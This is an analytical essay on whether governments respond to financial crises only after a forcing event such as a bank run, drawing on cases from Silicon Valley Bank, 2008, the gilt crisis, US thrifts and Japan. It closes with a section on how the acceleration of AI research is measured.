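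### What supervisors knew before the run

The authorities had less than a day between the start of mass withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank and the need to close it. Supervisors had been recording the bank's weaknesses for more than a year. Barr told the U.S. House of Representatives that near the end of 2021 they issued six findings about its liquidity management, and in November 2022 they issued another about interest-rate risk. In February 2023, staff used the bank as an example in a presentation to the Fed's governors. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

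In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough about the ones they found. Like the evidence about AI research automation, the supervisors' findings were confidential and open to argument, and came with no deadline for a decision.

This contrast is good evidence for premise 1, because largely the same agencies had the same money, legal powers and experience in 2022 and acted slowly. The difference on 9 March was that the bank could no longer pay. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the danger was also much greater by then, and officials would have had reason to hurry even if they had learned about it from a confidential memo.

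The earlier evidence was also a poor guide to which banks would have runs. Cipriani and colleagues looked at banks' cash, capital, uninsured deposits and unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022. A supervisor who flagged every bank in the worst tenth on at least one of these measures would have listed 198 banks. Only 13 of them had runs in March, and the list would have missed nine other banks that had runs.

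A hit rate of 13 in 198, or about 7%, is too low to justify closing banks, but it might justify cheaper measures. By the earlier formula, a measure is justified at this rate if failing to act costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. That condition is not hard to meet for an order to hold more cash, which costs a healthy bank some profit, while the failure of a large bank can cost billions. However, the 7% comes from a month with an unusual number of runs, and the case would be weaker in a quieter year. An order to build up cash would have helped Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, but it would have been too late by the evening of 9 March 2023, when the money was already leaving.

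## Interbank spreads, share prices and bond yields as crisis signals

In March 2023, few people outside the banks and the Fed could watch deposits leave, but anyone could look up a share price. The Minneapolis Fed's *Postcrisis use of financial market data in bank supervision* gives other reasons for supervisors to watch markets: investors have money at stake, prices combine many people's judgements into one number, and neither banks nor supervisors set them. The best-known price of the 2007–08 crisis came from a survey of banks, so it was not independent of them.

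### The extra cost of lending to a bank for three months

The London interbank offered rate, or Libor, was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. A three-month rate partly reflects where people expect overnight rates to go. To remove the effect of those expectations, analysts subtract the rate on an overnight indexed swap (OIS), a contract to exchange interest at a fixed rate for interest at whatever the overnight rate turns out to be, calculated on a notional sum that neither party lends.

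Sengupta and Tam (2008), in *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator*, give an example with a notional sum of $10 million. The fixed rate for three months is 2%, and the overnight rate averages 1.91%. The party receiving the fixed rate gets

(2.00% − 1.91%) × 3/12 × $10,000,000 = $2,250.

The two parties exchange only this difference, so a default would cost little, and the fixed rate is a good measure of the overnight rate that traders expect. If three-month Libor is 2.10%, the Libor–OIS spread is 0.10 percentage points, or 10 basis points. A bank that borrows $10 million for three months then pays about $2,500 more than it would expect to pay by borrowing overnight and renewing the loan daily. The lender receives this extra interest for giving up the chance to ask for its money back the next day.

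| Date | Spread (basis points) | Extra cost on $10 million for three months | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2007 | about 10 | $2,500 | Normal conditions |
| 14 September 2007 | 85 | $21,250 | Emergency funding for Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender |
| 6 December 2007 | 108 | $27,000 | Large write-downs at investment banks |
| 17 March 2008 | 83 | $20,750 | Collapse of Bear Stearns, an American investment bank |
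| 10 October 2008 | 365 | $91,250 | Aftermath of the failure of Lehman Brothers, a larger one |

Taylor and Williams (2009), in *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, calculated that the spread averaged 11 basis points from December 2001 to 8 August 2007, with a standard deviation of about 4. Over the following year it averaged 67 basis points, which is 14 standard deviations above the old average, so the change was clear without a sequential test.

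The authorities still took a long time to respond on a large scale. The spread jumped on 9 August 2007, and the New York Fed supplied extra cash the next day. The Fed then made its direct loans to banks cheaper, but few banks wanted them. It started a major new lending programme in December, four months after the jump, and Congress passed a rescue act almost 14 months after the jump. The quicker rescues in between, of Northern Rock and Bear Stearns, came when each firm was running out of cash. This weakens premise 1, because an immediate and very public signal did not by itself produce a fast rescue.

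The spread was also slow to signal losses. According to *Questions and Answers about the Financial Crisis* (Gorton, 2010), a paper for the official American inquiry, an index of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) began to deteriorate in January 2007. The Libor–OIS spread, however, stayed almost flat until August.

### Fear of default or shortage of cash

A bank might charge more for a three-month loan because it fears the borrower will default, or because it might need the cash before the loan is repaid. Central bank loans can relieve a shortage of cash, but doubts about solvency call for new capital or closures, which first require finding out which banks have lost money. The San Francisco Fed (2009) argued that central banks should try to reduce a premium for scarce cash, whereas a premium for default risk may mean the market is working properly.

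The spread would be high under either explanation. In terms of the sequential test, a reading of 100 basis points is overwhelming evidence against normal times, but its log-likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to zero. More such readings would not show which explanation is right, so researchers had to look for other data.

Taylor and Williams compared the spread with the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a borrower's default. In daily data from January 2007 to August 2008, a rise of one percentage point in the median swap price for banks in the Libor survey was associated with a rise of 0.56 to 0.69 points in the spread, depending on which bank borrowing rate they used. They also argued that a bank merely short of cash could have raised it by selling certificates of deposit to investors outside banking. But the rates on those certificates followed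 Libor closely, as one would expect if all lenders were worried about default.

Their result is weaker when the calculation allows for the spread's strong tendency to stay near the previous day's level. The figure for Libor then falls from 0.56 to 0.15, which is slightly less than twice its standard error. Taylor and Williams suggest that day-to-day measurement error may explain the fall.

The Fed's December programme tested the other explanation. It auctioned loans, typically for 28 days, to banks that could offer collateral. Spreads fell over the next few weeks, and in February 2008 Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, said the auctions might have helped significantly. Spreads soon widened again. Taylor and Williams found no robust effect from the auctions, while a study by McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang found that the programme reduced spreads by more than 50 basis points in total.

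The San Francisco Fed called the evidence mixed. In its own analysis, the price of default insurance explained about 44% of the variation in the spread. Default risk and a shortage of cash are hard to separate, so the other 56% can't simply be attributed to a shortage of cash. If lenders expect a cash shortage to force a bank to sell good loans at ruinous prices, they will also fear that the bank will default, and the price of default insurance will rise.

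Even people who trusted the figures behind the spread could disagree about what it meant, and there were reasons to doubt the figures. Libor was based on banks' estimates rather than actual loans. Late each morning, a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. An honest answer could make a weak bank look weak, and when three-month lending dried up, there were few real loans to check it against. In October 2008 the blog Interfluidity described the spread as starting from "what banks claim they have to pay". In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million for misreporting, which included lowering its answers during the crisis to avoid looking weak.

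The misreporting does little to weaken the evidence of an emergency. Taylor and Williams knew of doubts about the survey, so they repeated their tests with two other rates, including the one on certificates of deposit, and found the same jump. Banks that wanted to look healthy would also have reported rates that were too low, so the true spread may have been even higher and the alarm more justified.

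The Fed's decisions on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, show how little the crisis signals determined the response. The Fed's rate-setting committee left its main interest rate at 2%, citing concern about inflation as well as growth. The same day, the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG. There was also a good argument for cutting rates, since many loans were tied to Libor and a wider spread made them more expensive, but the committee did not cut them until 8 October.

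### A run in the repo market

Economists also disagree about where the panic took place. An investment fund that wants to keep $100 million safe overnight can't rely on deposit insurance, which covers far smaller sums. It can instead lend the money to a securities dealer, which hands over bonds and agrees to buy them back the next day for slightly more. This is a sale and repurchase agreement, or repo. The fund can decline to renew the loan, much as a depositor can withdraw.

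A lender can also ask for more collateral. Suppose a dealer owns $100 million of bonds and can borrow $98 million against them. The 2% difference, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bonds fall in value. If lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the dealer can borrow only $80 million and has to find $18 million elsewhere or sell bonds. The lenders have in effect withdrawn $18 million without the queues of a traditional bank run.

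In *Slapped in the Face by the Invisible Hand*, Gorton (2009) argues that a run of this kind began in August 2007. Dealers sold whatever they could, which would explain why prices also fell for bonds backed by student loans, credit cards and car loans. Gorton told the inquiry that traders in these markets could see the run, but regulators, politicians and journalists could not. The public saw only its effects, and according to InvestmentNews' *The Panic of 2007 started in shadows*, many people mistook these for the cause. This mistake could easily lead to the wrong remedy. An official who takes a bond's fire-sale price as its true value will conclude that the owner is insolvent, when the owner might only need a loan.

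Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, challenged the size of this run. They found that repo lending against private asset-backed bonds fell almost to zero, but the drop was only $182 billion, which was small compared with the fall in asset-backed commercial paper, another kind of short-term debt. Their data cover loans from nonbank lenders to dealers, so they could have missed a run among dealers and hedge funds. Seven years after the spread jumped, specialists still disagreed about which market the lenders had fled.

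### When a price includes the expected rescue

Even if investors knew exactly what each bank was worth and priced it honestly, a supervisor could still have trouble using prices to decide which banks to rescue, because prices also depend on what investors expect the supervisor to do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) sets out this feedback problem mathematically.

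Suppose a rescue adds 10 to a bank's value, and the supervisor wants to rescue only banks worth less than 50. Investors will pay 55 for a bank worth 45, because they expect a rescue to add 10. They will also pay 55 for a bank that is worth 55 without a rescue. The two banks have the same price, so the supervisor cannot tell from the price which one to rescue.

Every price between 50 and 60 is ambiguous in the same way. A price of 52 could mean that the bank is worth 42 or 52. A price below 50 can only mean that the bank is worth less than 40, and a price above 60 can only mean that it is sound. The supervisor can therefore use prices to identify the extreme cases, but prices are ambiguous for banks near the line, where the supervisor most needs help.

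If the supervisor has no information besides the weak bank's price, no price is consistent with what the supervisor would do on seeing it. The bank is worth 45 without a rescue and 55 with one. If a price of 45 led to a rescue, anyone who bought at 45 would soon own something worth 55, so buyers would bid the price up to 55. At that price the supervisor would see no reason to act, and the buyers would have overpaid for a bank worth 45. Bond and colleagues show that this can make trading break down in a simple trading game.

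Other information about the bank can solve this problem. Suppose a bank's price is consistent with a value of either 45 or 55, and a supervisor can estimate the value to within 4 points. The estimate will fall between 41 and 49 if the bank is worth 45, and between 51 and 59 if it is worth 55, so the supervisor can tell which value is right. If the error can be as large as 6 points, the ranges become 39 to 51 and 49 to 61, and an estimate of 50 fits both. In general, the supervisor's error has to be less than half the benefit of the rescue. Even a somewhat smaller error can allow mistaken rescues if investors expect them and bid up the prices of banks just above the rescue threshold.

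The problem also depends on who gains from the intervention. Suppose closing a bank costs its shareholders 10. A bank worth 45 then trades at 35, no bank trades between 40 and 50, and each price fits only one value. Share prices would have been more useful in this respect in March 2023, when the authorities protected depositors and let shareholders take the losses. The problem would instead affect the prices of whatever the government protects. If lenders expect a government to rescue the banks they lend to, a low interbank spread could mean either that the banks are sound or that the lenders don't care whether they are.

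Bond and colleagues suggest watching several securities at once, publishing what the supervisor knows, or creating a market in bets on whether a rescue will happen. If a bank trades at 55 and investors are nearly certain of a rescue, it must be the bank worth 45. Bond and Goldstein (2015) later find in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on prices, because its own policy affects how informative they are.

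This is all theoretical, and it assumes that investors know more than they did in 2008. But share prices that September probably reflected the expectation of a rescue, and on the 29th investors suddenly could no longer count on one.

### Why members of the House changed their votes

The Bush administration had asked Congress for $700 billion, mainly to buy troubled mortgage assets from financial firms. The House of Representatives voted on the bailout bill on the afternoon of 29 September 2008. Traders watched the count on television while members of the House followed the stock market. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Bailout bill slapped aside record stock plunge*, Joe Crowley, a Democrat from New York, shouted "Six hundred points!" and jabbed his thumb downward as the votes against the bill added up. The bill failed by 228 votes to 205.

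In *The $700 Billion Bailout*, Ramírez used minute-by-minute prices and found that the S&P 500 share index fell by nearly 1% at about 1:50 p.m., when it became clear that the bill had lost. By the close it was down nearly 9%, and the Dow Jones had lost 777 points, or 7%. Shares of the largest banks fell by more than the market as a whole. A fall in prices can rarely be connected so closely with one decision, so members who had voted no could hardly blame that afternoon's losses on something else.

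On Friday 3 October the House passed a revised bill by 263 votes to 171. Fifty-eight members had switched from no to yes, and one from yes to no. Twelve switches to yes would have been enough to reverse Monday's result.

Many of the switchers mentioned the market. Howard Coble, a Republican from North Carolina, told The Washington Times (2008) that calls to his office had been nine to one against the bill, and that the balance flipped after Monday's market fall. Prices may put pressure on politicians mainly by alarming their constituents. Most members of Congress don't have to understand an interbank spread to notice when constituents are frightened for their savings.

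However, much else changed in those four days. The Senate added $150 billion of tax breaks and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. Barack Obama, then the Democratic candidate for president, telephoned members who had voted no. Elijah Cummings, a Democrat, said he switched after one of these calls and might have felt differently on Monday if it had come earlier, according to The Hill's *House reverses course, approves bailout bill*. On Friday morning, hours before the vote, the government reported the biggest fall in employment in more than five years, according to CNNMoney's *Bailout becomes law*. Lobbyists also worked all week. With one reversal and so many possible causes, nobody can say how many of the 58 switched because of the market.

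Ramírez objects that every member saw the same fall in share prices, so the fall cannot explain why some of them switched and others did not. He found that conservatives and the most powerful members were less likely to switch. Contributions from the American Bankers Association, which had lobbied for the higher deposit insurance limit, made weaker members more likely to switch. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, also found that contributions from the financial industry were associated with votes for the rescue, and that conservatives responded less to such pressure.

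These comparisons explain who switched, but not why anyone did. If Monday's fall made every member a little more willing to vote yes, only those already close to doing so would have changed sides. Contributions and ideology could help determine who was close. Support was probably also wider than the vote shows. About 30 no votes appeared within seconds of the bill reaching the 218 votes it needed to pass, and The Hill took this as a sign that dozens of members had promised to support it only if necessary.

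The market had made inaction risky, but voting for the bailout was also politically risky for many House members. Only 15 of the 41 incumbents in the most danger of losing their seats voted for the second bill, compared with 61% of the whole House. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* reports that Sue Myrick, a Republican who switched her vote to support the bill, said she might lose her race because of it.

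Prices were a much less clear signal of whether the new law was any good. The Dow was up about 200 points before Friday's vote but closed down 157. The Libor–OIS spread reached 365 basis points a week later.

### Five days in the gilt market

British government bonds are called gilts. When their price falls, their yield (the annual return to someone who buys at today's price) rises. On Friday 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts in what became known as the mini-budget. The following Wednesday, the Bank of England began buying gilts to stop a collapse in their price. In a letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described the days in between.

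Long-term yields rose by 30 basis points on the Friday, and the 30-year yield rose by about 50 more on Monday. Until then, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 29. But a rise in yields was not in itself a reason to intervene. Central banks around the world were raising interest rates to fight inflation, and the Bank of England was about to start selling gilts. Investors might simply have wanted a higher return on British government debt.

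The Bank learned of a more dangerous cause by talking to fund managers. Many pension schemes invested in funds that borrowed money to hold more gilts, a strategy known as liability-driven investment (LDI). Such a fund might hold £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If the gilts lose 30% of their value, they are worth £70 million, and the fund's capital after debt falls from £50 million to £20 million. The fund then has to get more cash from its pension schemes or sell gilts. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and the funds' remaining capital shrinks too.

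The pension schemes themselves might have been better off. Higher yields reduce the present value of pensions due decades from now, and Cunliffe noted that this reduction could outweigh a scheme's losses on its investments. So a scheme could be growing more solvent while its LDI fund was days from collapse, and nobody could have worked this out from the yield alone.

The managers first raised concerns with the Bank on Friday. By Monday evening, their warnings, taken at face value, implied forced sales of at least £50 billion in a market that traded about £12 billion on a normal day. On Tuesday morning, yields fell by 20 basis points and the outlook improved. Yields then rose by 67 basis points, and that evening several managers said that multiple funds were likely to owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next morning.

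This was a forcing event with a deadline of less than a day. Bank staff worked overnight to design the purchases, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank announced the plan late on Wednesday morning, and the 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day but bought only £3.7 billion in total over the first six days. Such a large effect from so few purchases fits the diagnosis of forced selling. If investors had only wanted a higher return on British debt, a small, temporary programme would probably have lowered yields much less.

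Bond and colleagues' model suggests that an official with good private information can make better use of a market price, and the gilt crisis is a good example. Anyone could see from yields that something was badly wrong, but the Bank learned from the managers' calls what the problem was, how much money was involved and how long it had to act. The Bank was also better prepared because in 2018 it had examined the risks of borrowing by LDI funds. However, it had considered a rise in interest rates of up to 100 basis points, and the 30-year yield rose by 160 basis points in a few days.

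In 2008 American officials acted without a comparably clear diagnosis. Prices had shown that the financial system was in urgent trouble, and Congress didn't have to decide on the right remedy because the rescue act allowed the Treasury both to buy troubled assets and to take ownership stakes in banks. By mid-October the Treasury had shifted from the asset purchases it had proposed to Congress to putting capital directly into large banks. Premise 1 is therefore about right if "hard to dispute" means that an emergency existed, but people still disputed its cause and cure long after the rescue had begun.

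## Financial crises without a run: American thrifts and Japanese banks

If runs and falling prices made governments act faster in 1933, 2008 and 2023, governments should have acted more slowly when banks lost just as much money but depositors stayed calm. Two such crises hit American mortgage lenders in the 1980s and Japanese banks in the 1990s, and in both the response took years. But both governments also lacked money for a rescue, met resistance from the industry and hoped the losses would shrink, and any of these could explain the delay.

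### How thrifts became insolvent and kept their depositors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took savings deposits and lent the money to homebuyers, mostly at fixed interest rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more but earned no more on their old mortgages. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8%, which might have been worth only $80,000 to a buyer who could earn more elsewhere. A thrift that owed depositors $100,000 against this mortgage was $20,000 short, even if the borrower had never missed a payment. This loss would shrink only if interest rates fell, unlike a loss from a hurried sale, which would disappear if everyone stayed calm.

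The roughly 4,000 federally insured thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 of them, with about a third of the industry's assets, were insolvent if one counts only tangible assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, while their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion.

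In 1980 Congress raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and savers below the limit expected to get their money back even if their thrift was insolvent. A failing thrift could therefore attract deposits by offering a higher interest rate. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, then failed in March 1984. Thrifts as a whole took in more than $120 billion of new money in 1983 and 1984. They would have seemed to be thriving to anyone who judged them by their deposits, as officials judged Silicon Valley Bank.

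### Accounting rules that hid the losses

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and ran the FSLIC, made the losses harder to see. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It also let a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss spread the loss over ten years and count the still-unrecorded part as an asset.

The rule on goodwill had an even larger effect. Suppose a healthy thrift took over the one in the example, acquiring an $80,000 mortgage and $100,000 of deposits. Its accountants recorded the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 they could write this off over as many as 40 years, or $500 a year. But the borrower still owed $100,000 on a mortgage that the books valued at $80,000, so the accountants also added that $20,000 difference to income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. The merger produced a reported profit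 of $1,500 a year for a decade. Before July 1982, thrifts had to write off goodwill over ten years, so the two entries would have cancelled out.

Goodwill in the industry rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, or two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported under the Board's rules. The Board had loosened those rules, and it also used them to decide when it could act against a thrift. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent by the Board's measure, compared with 695 by the tangible measure.

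Officials knew about many of the losses but disagreed about whether they mattered. According to the FDIC, many thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would end when interest rates returned to normal. Roger Mehle, a Treasury official, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because borrowers paid them in cash, while the thrifts credited most of the interest they owed to savers' accounts instead of paying it out. He was right that an insolvent thrift could keep operating as long as savers left their money in it. Interest rates fell sharply in 1983, and many thrifts became profitable again. But others had made risky loans to property developers, partly because the owner of an insolvent thrift would keep any gains while the insurer bore most of the losses. By 1985, 705 thrifts were insolvent by the tangible measure.

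### The delay until 1989

A price signal eventually appeared. Insolvent thrifts in Texas bid so aggressively for deposits that by 1987 even sound banks there were paying an extra half a percentage point or more, known as the Texas premium. The premium was public, but it created no deadline, because an insolvent thrift could pay the higher rate out of new deposits.

By the end of 1986 the FSLIC was itself insolvent. The thrift industry fought attempts to give the FSLIC more money, and in 1987 Congress let it borrow only $10.8 billion, and no more than $3.75 billion in any 12 months. By the end of 1988 its deficit had reached $75 billion. Even so, the crisis hardly came up in that year's presidential campaign, partly because both parties shared the blame. George H. W. Bush proposed a clean-up on 6 February 1989, 17 days after taking office. In August Congress abolished the FSLIC and provided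 $50 billion for a new agency to close failed thrifts.

Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, found that 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets failed from 1986 to 1995. They put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. The total is about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983, but the difference overstates how much delay added to the cost, because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and some of the thrifts that failed later were sound in 1983. Officials still didn't know how large the problem was when the clean-up began. Their forecast of the new agency's losses rose from $50 billion in August 1989 to between $100 billion and $160 billion in June 1991, partly because examiners had visited thrifts too rarely to correct their accounts.

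Some thrifts without federal insurance did suffer runs. In March 1985, a securities dealer in Florida collapsed, and Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati lost enough to exhaust the private fund that insured thrifts in Ohio. Depositors began queuing at other thrifts that relied on the fund, and on 15 March, less than two weeks after the dealer's collapse, the governor closed about 70 of them. Ohio's fund was inadequate, as the federal one was, so the run is probably why the authorities acted quickly. However, closing 70 small thrifts was also much easier than getting Congress to pay for closing hundreds.

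Mutual savings banks are evidence for the opposite view. At first their crisis was similar to the thrifts', and they also had federal deposit insurance, but their insurer, the FDIC, had enough money to close the failing ones without waiting for a run. It let some of the others operate with little capital while tightly restricting what they did. Some of these banks failed later, but at a far lower cost than the thrifts.

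### Japan's bad loans, 1992 to 1997

Japanese share prices fell by nearly 40% in 1990, and property prices began a long decline the next year. Banks had lent heavily to property companies. In October 1992 the finance ministry, which supervised the banks, published an estimate that the major banks had ¥12 trillion of bad loans. Nelson and Tanaka (2014), in *Dealing with a banking crisis*, report that the Bank of Japan had privately given the ministry an estimate of more than ¥40 trillion. By late 1992 the ministry had estimated in a confidential paper that bad loans across the banking system came to ¥50 trillion, about 10% of GDP. The published figure was lower partly because it covered fewer banks and used a narrower definition of bad loans.

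The ministry's paper nevertheless concluded that the major banks could deal with the loans over time. Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa suggested in 1992 that the government might need to use public money. Nobuyuki Teramura, then head of the ministry's banking bureau, later said he had thought a law for this was neither politically feasible nor necessary when the crisis was not yet systemic. This is unusually direct evidence for premise 1, because a senior official cited the absence of a wider crisis as a reason for not preparing. The ministry also privately urged banks to write down bad loans and stop paying dividends, but bankers refused because they feared criticism from shareholders.

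The Bank of Japan had a different problem, which Nakaso (2001), who led its crisis team, describes in *The financial crisis in Japan during the 1990s*. By early 1993 the Bank had recognised that the danger might be larger than most people believed. Winning support for using public money would have meant explaining the danger to the public, which might have started a run. The authorities chose to avoid that risk and dealt with failures one at a time.

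Japanese banks kept lending to weak borrowers to avoid recording losses. When two credit cooperatives failed in December 1994, the authorities asked nearly every financial institution in the country to help pay for a new bank to take over their deposits. Hyogo Bank failed in August 1995 and turned out to have 25 times as many bad loans as it had published. In 1996 the government spent ¥685 billion on the collapse of several housing lenders, and the public was so angry that politicians hardly dared to mention using more public money.

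Nakaso argues that if depositors and investors had understood the condition of individual banks, the authorities would have had to act decisively. But investors had some idea of it. Banks' share prices had generally been falling since 1990, and rating agencies had repeatedly downgraded the banks. The government could tolerate falling share prices for years because they didn't stop the banks from paying depositors.

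### November 1997 and the capital injections

On 3 November 1997 Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized brokerage, filed for court protection. It defaulted on ¥8.3 billion of loans in the market where banks lend to each other. The sum was small, but nobody had defaulted in that market before, and lenders soon preferred to leave their money at the Bank of Japan. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank failed on 17 November, and Yamaichi Securities, one of the country's four largest brokerages, failed on 24 November. A regional bank failed two days later. That morning, according to *Lessons of the 1997 Financial Crisis in Japan*, the Bank of Japan telephoned the finance ministry to report that people were queuing outside banks.

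By February 1998 parliament had made ¥30 trillion of public money available, and on 30 March the government put ¥1.8 trillion of capital into the banks. This was the first capital injection, and it came after more than five years of delay and four months after the queues.

The capital injection was quick but poorly designed. Because no bank wanted to look weak, the major banks all applied together, for almost identical amounts. The committee that approved the applications had no direct access to supervisors' detailed information about individual banks. Two of the banks that received capital, Long-Term Credit Bank and Nippon Credit Bank, turned out to be insolvent later that year.

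No law yet allowed the government to take over a bank as large as Long-Term Credit Bank. While parliament debated one in the summer of 1998, the Bank of Japan estimated every day how much longer Long-Term Credit Bank could keep raising money. By Nakaso's account, it could barely have lasted another day when the government nationalised it on 23 October. In March 1999 the government injected another ¥7.5 trillion into 15 banks, this time after inspectors had estimated how much each bank needed to cover its expected losses. The run had persuaded politicians to spend money, but the government took another 16 months to spend enough and to base the amounts on such estimates.

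### The damage done by quiet crises

A slow response might be reasonable if a banking crisis did little harm without a run. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, tested this by collecting bank share prices and dividends from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016, many of them from old newspapers. They identified years in which bank shares lost more than 30%, then read historical accounts to find out whether depositors or other lenders had suddenly withdrawn money within three years of each crash. They defined panics broadly so that few crashes with runs would be counted as crashes without them.

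The main estimates compare what happened after 109 crashes without a panic and 34 with one. They allow for large falls in other companies' share prices, recent economic growth and recent changes in lending.

| Three years after a crash in bank shares | Without a panic | With a panic |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | −2.8% | −4.9% |
| Change in bank credit as a share of GDP | −3.4 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

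In the version published in 2021, GDP falls by 2.7% without a panic, according to MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics*. Some of the crashes without a panic may have been only swings in the stock market, so the researchers also looked at crashes in which many banks failed. In these, GDP fell by about 5% with or without a panic. This gives governments little reason to assume that a crisis without a panic is mild, though it doesn't prove that bank losses caused the falls in GDP, since investors may sell bank shares because they expect a recession.

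When panics did occur, they came on average about seven months after bank shares had fallen 30% from their peak. A government that watched share prices would often have had some warning, but not always. Baron and colleagues found crashes in American bank shares in 1974 and 1990 but none in between, when hundreds of thrifts were insolvent. Their index tracks banks, and in 1980 four-fifths of federally insured thrifts had no shareholders.

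### Was the missing run to blame?

Himino (2021), in *The Japanese Banking Crisis*, notes that seven years passed between the peak in Japanese asset prices and the systemic crisis, compared with one to three years in most other countries. He asks whether officials made things worse by waiting or had to wait because they lacked the money and legal powers for an orderly clean-up. The cases can be sorted by whether there was a run and whether the authorities already had the means to act.

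| | Money and powers largely ready | Money or powers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: a guarantee within days | Ohio thrifts, 1985: closure in under two weeks. Japan from November 1997: first capital in four months |
| No run | Mutual savings banks, 1980s: the FDIC closed failing banks | Federally insured thrifts: over six years. Japan, 1992–97: over five years without a general rescue |

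The right-hand column supports premise 1, because governments that lacked the means to act responded much faster once there was a run. The bottom row suggests that money also mattered, because the FDIC dealt with savings banks while the FSLIC left thrifts open.

A lack of insurance money or legal powers explains why a regulator waits, but not why the legislature fails to provide them. Japan's deposit insurer had ¥390 billion in early 1996, and by October 1998 parliament had made ¥60 trillion available. The Japanese government could not nationalise a failing bank until parliament gave it that power in October 1998, after the run. Weak powers explain less about the thrifts, because the Bank Board's enforcement powers were similar to those of the bank regulators. The Board rarely used them, and through 1984 it generally had only five enforcement lawyers.

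Lobbying may also depend on whether there is a run. The owners of an insolvent thrift gained from delay because they could keep gambling with insured deposits, whereas the owners of a bank that is running out of cash want help immediately. The thrift industry lobbied against the rescue of its insurer in 1987, while bankers lobbied for the bailout in 2008.

The hope that property prices would recover is the hardest explanation to dismiss. In 1993 the Japanese ministry arranged a restructuring of the housing lenders' debts on the assumption that prices would rise by 25% over ten years. The ministry already had a bad-loan estimate four times the published one, so better information alone would probably not have changed its policy. A run might have changed it, because a bank that runs out of cash can't wait ten years for prices to recover.

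These two crises therefore support a narrower version of premise 1, in which the lack of a forcing event mattered more than the lack of information. Even this is uncertain, because the Japanese government might have acted in 1998 without a run. By the time depositors ran, losses had grown, and the Asian financial crisis and a tax rise had weakened the economy. The American law of 1989 shows that a legislature can eventually act without a national run. Baron and colleagues' 143 crashes would allow a much better test if someone recorded how long each government took to respond, and what money and powers it had when the losses began.

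## How the acceleration of AI research is measured

There is no agreed unit for measuring the acceleration of AI research, whereas Japanese officials who disagreed about the size of their banks' losses all counted them in yen. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, its staff said in October 2026 that AI made them about 12 times faster, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. These figures could all be right, because the first measures the amount of code, the second measures people's impression of their own speed, and only the third measures an acceleration of AI progress.

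### Asking the staff

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and chose at random which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a lot since then, so today's researchers may not make the same mistake. In a discussion of the trial summarised by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, one participant suggested that people are especially bad at remembering how long tasks took, even when their sense of being productive agrees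 with other measurements.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

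Staff can also give accurate answers that mislead. METR (2026) designed its own survey of AI users to separate speed from value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. The speed-up is 30-fold, but the chart adds little value if the researcher would otherwise have made do with a rough sketch.

The same problem affects a method that doesn't depend on memory. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which staff chose to use AI, some of which may not have been worth doing without it.

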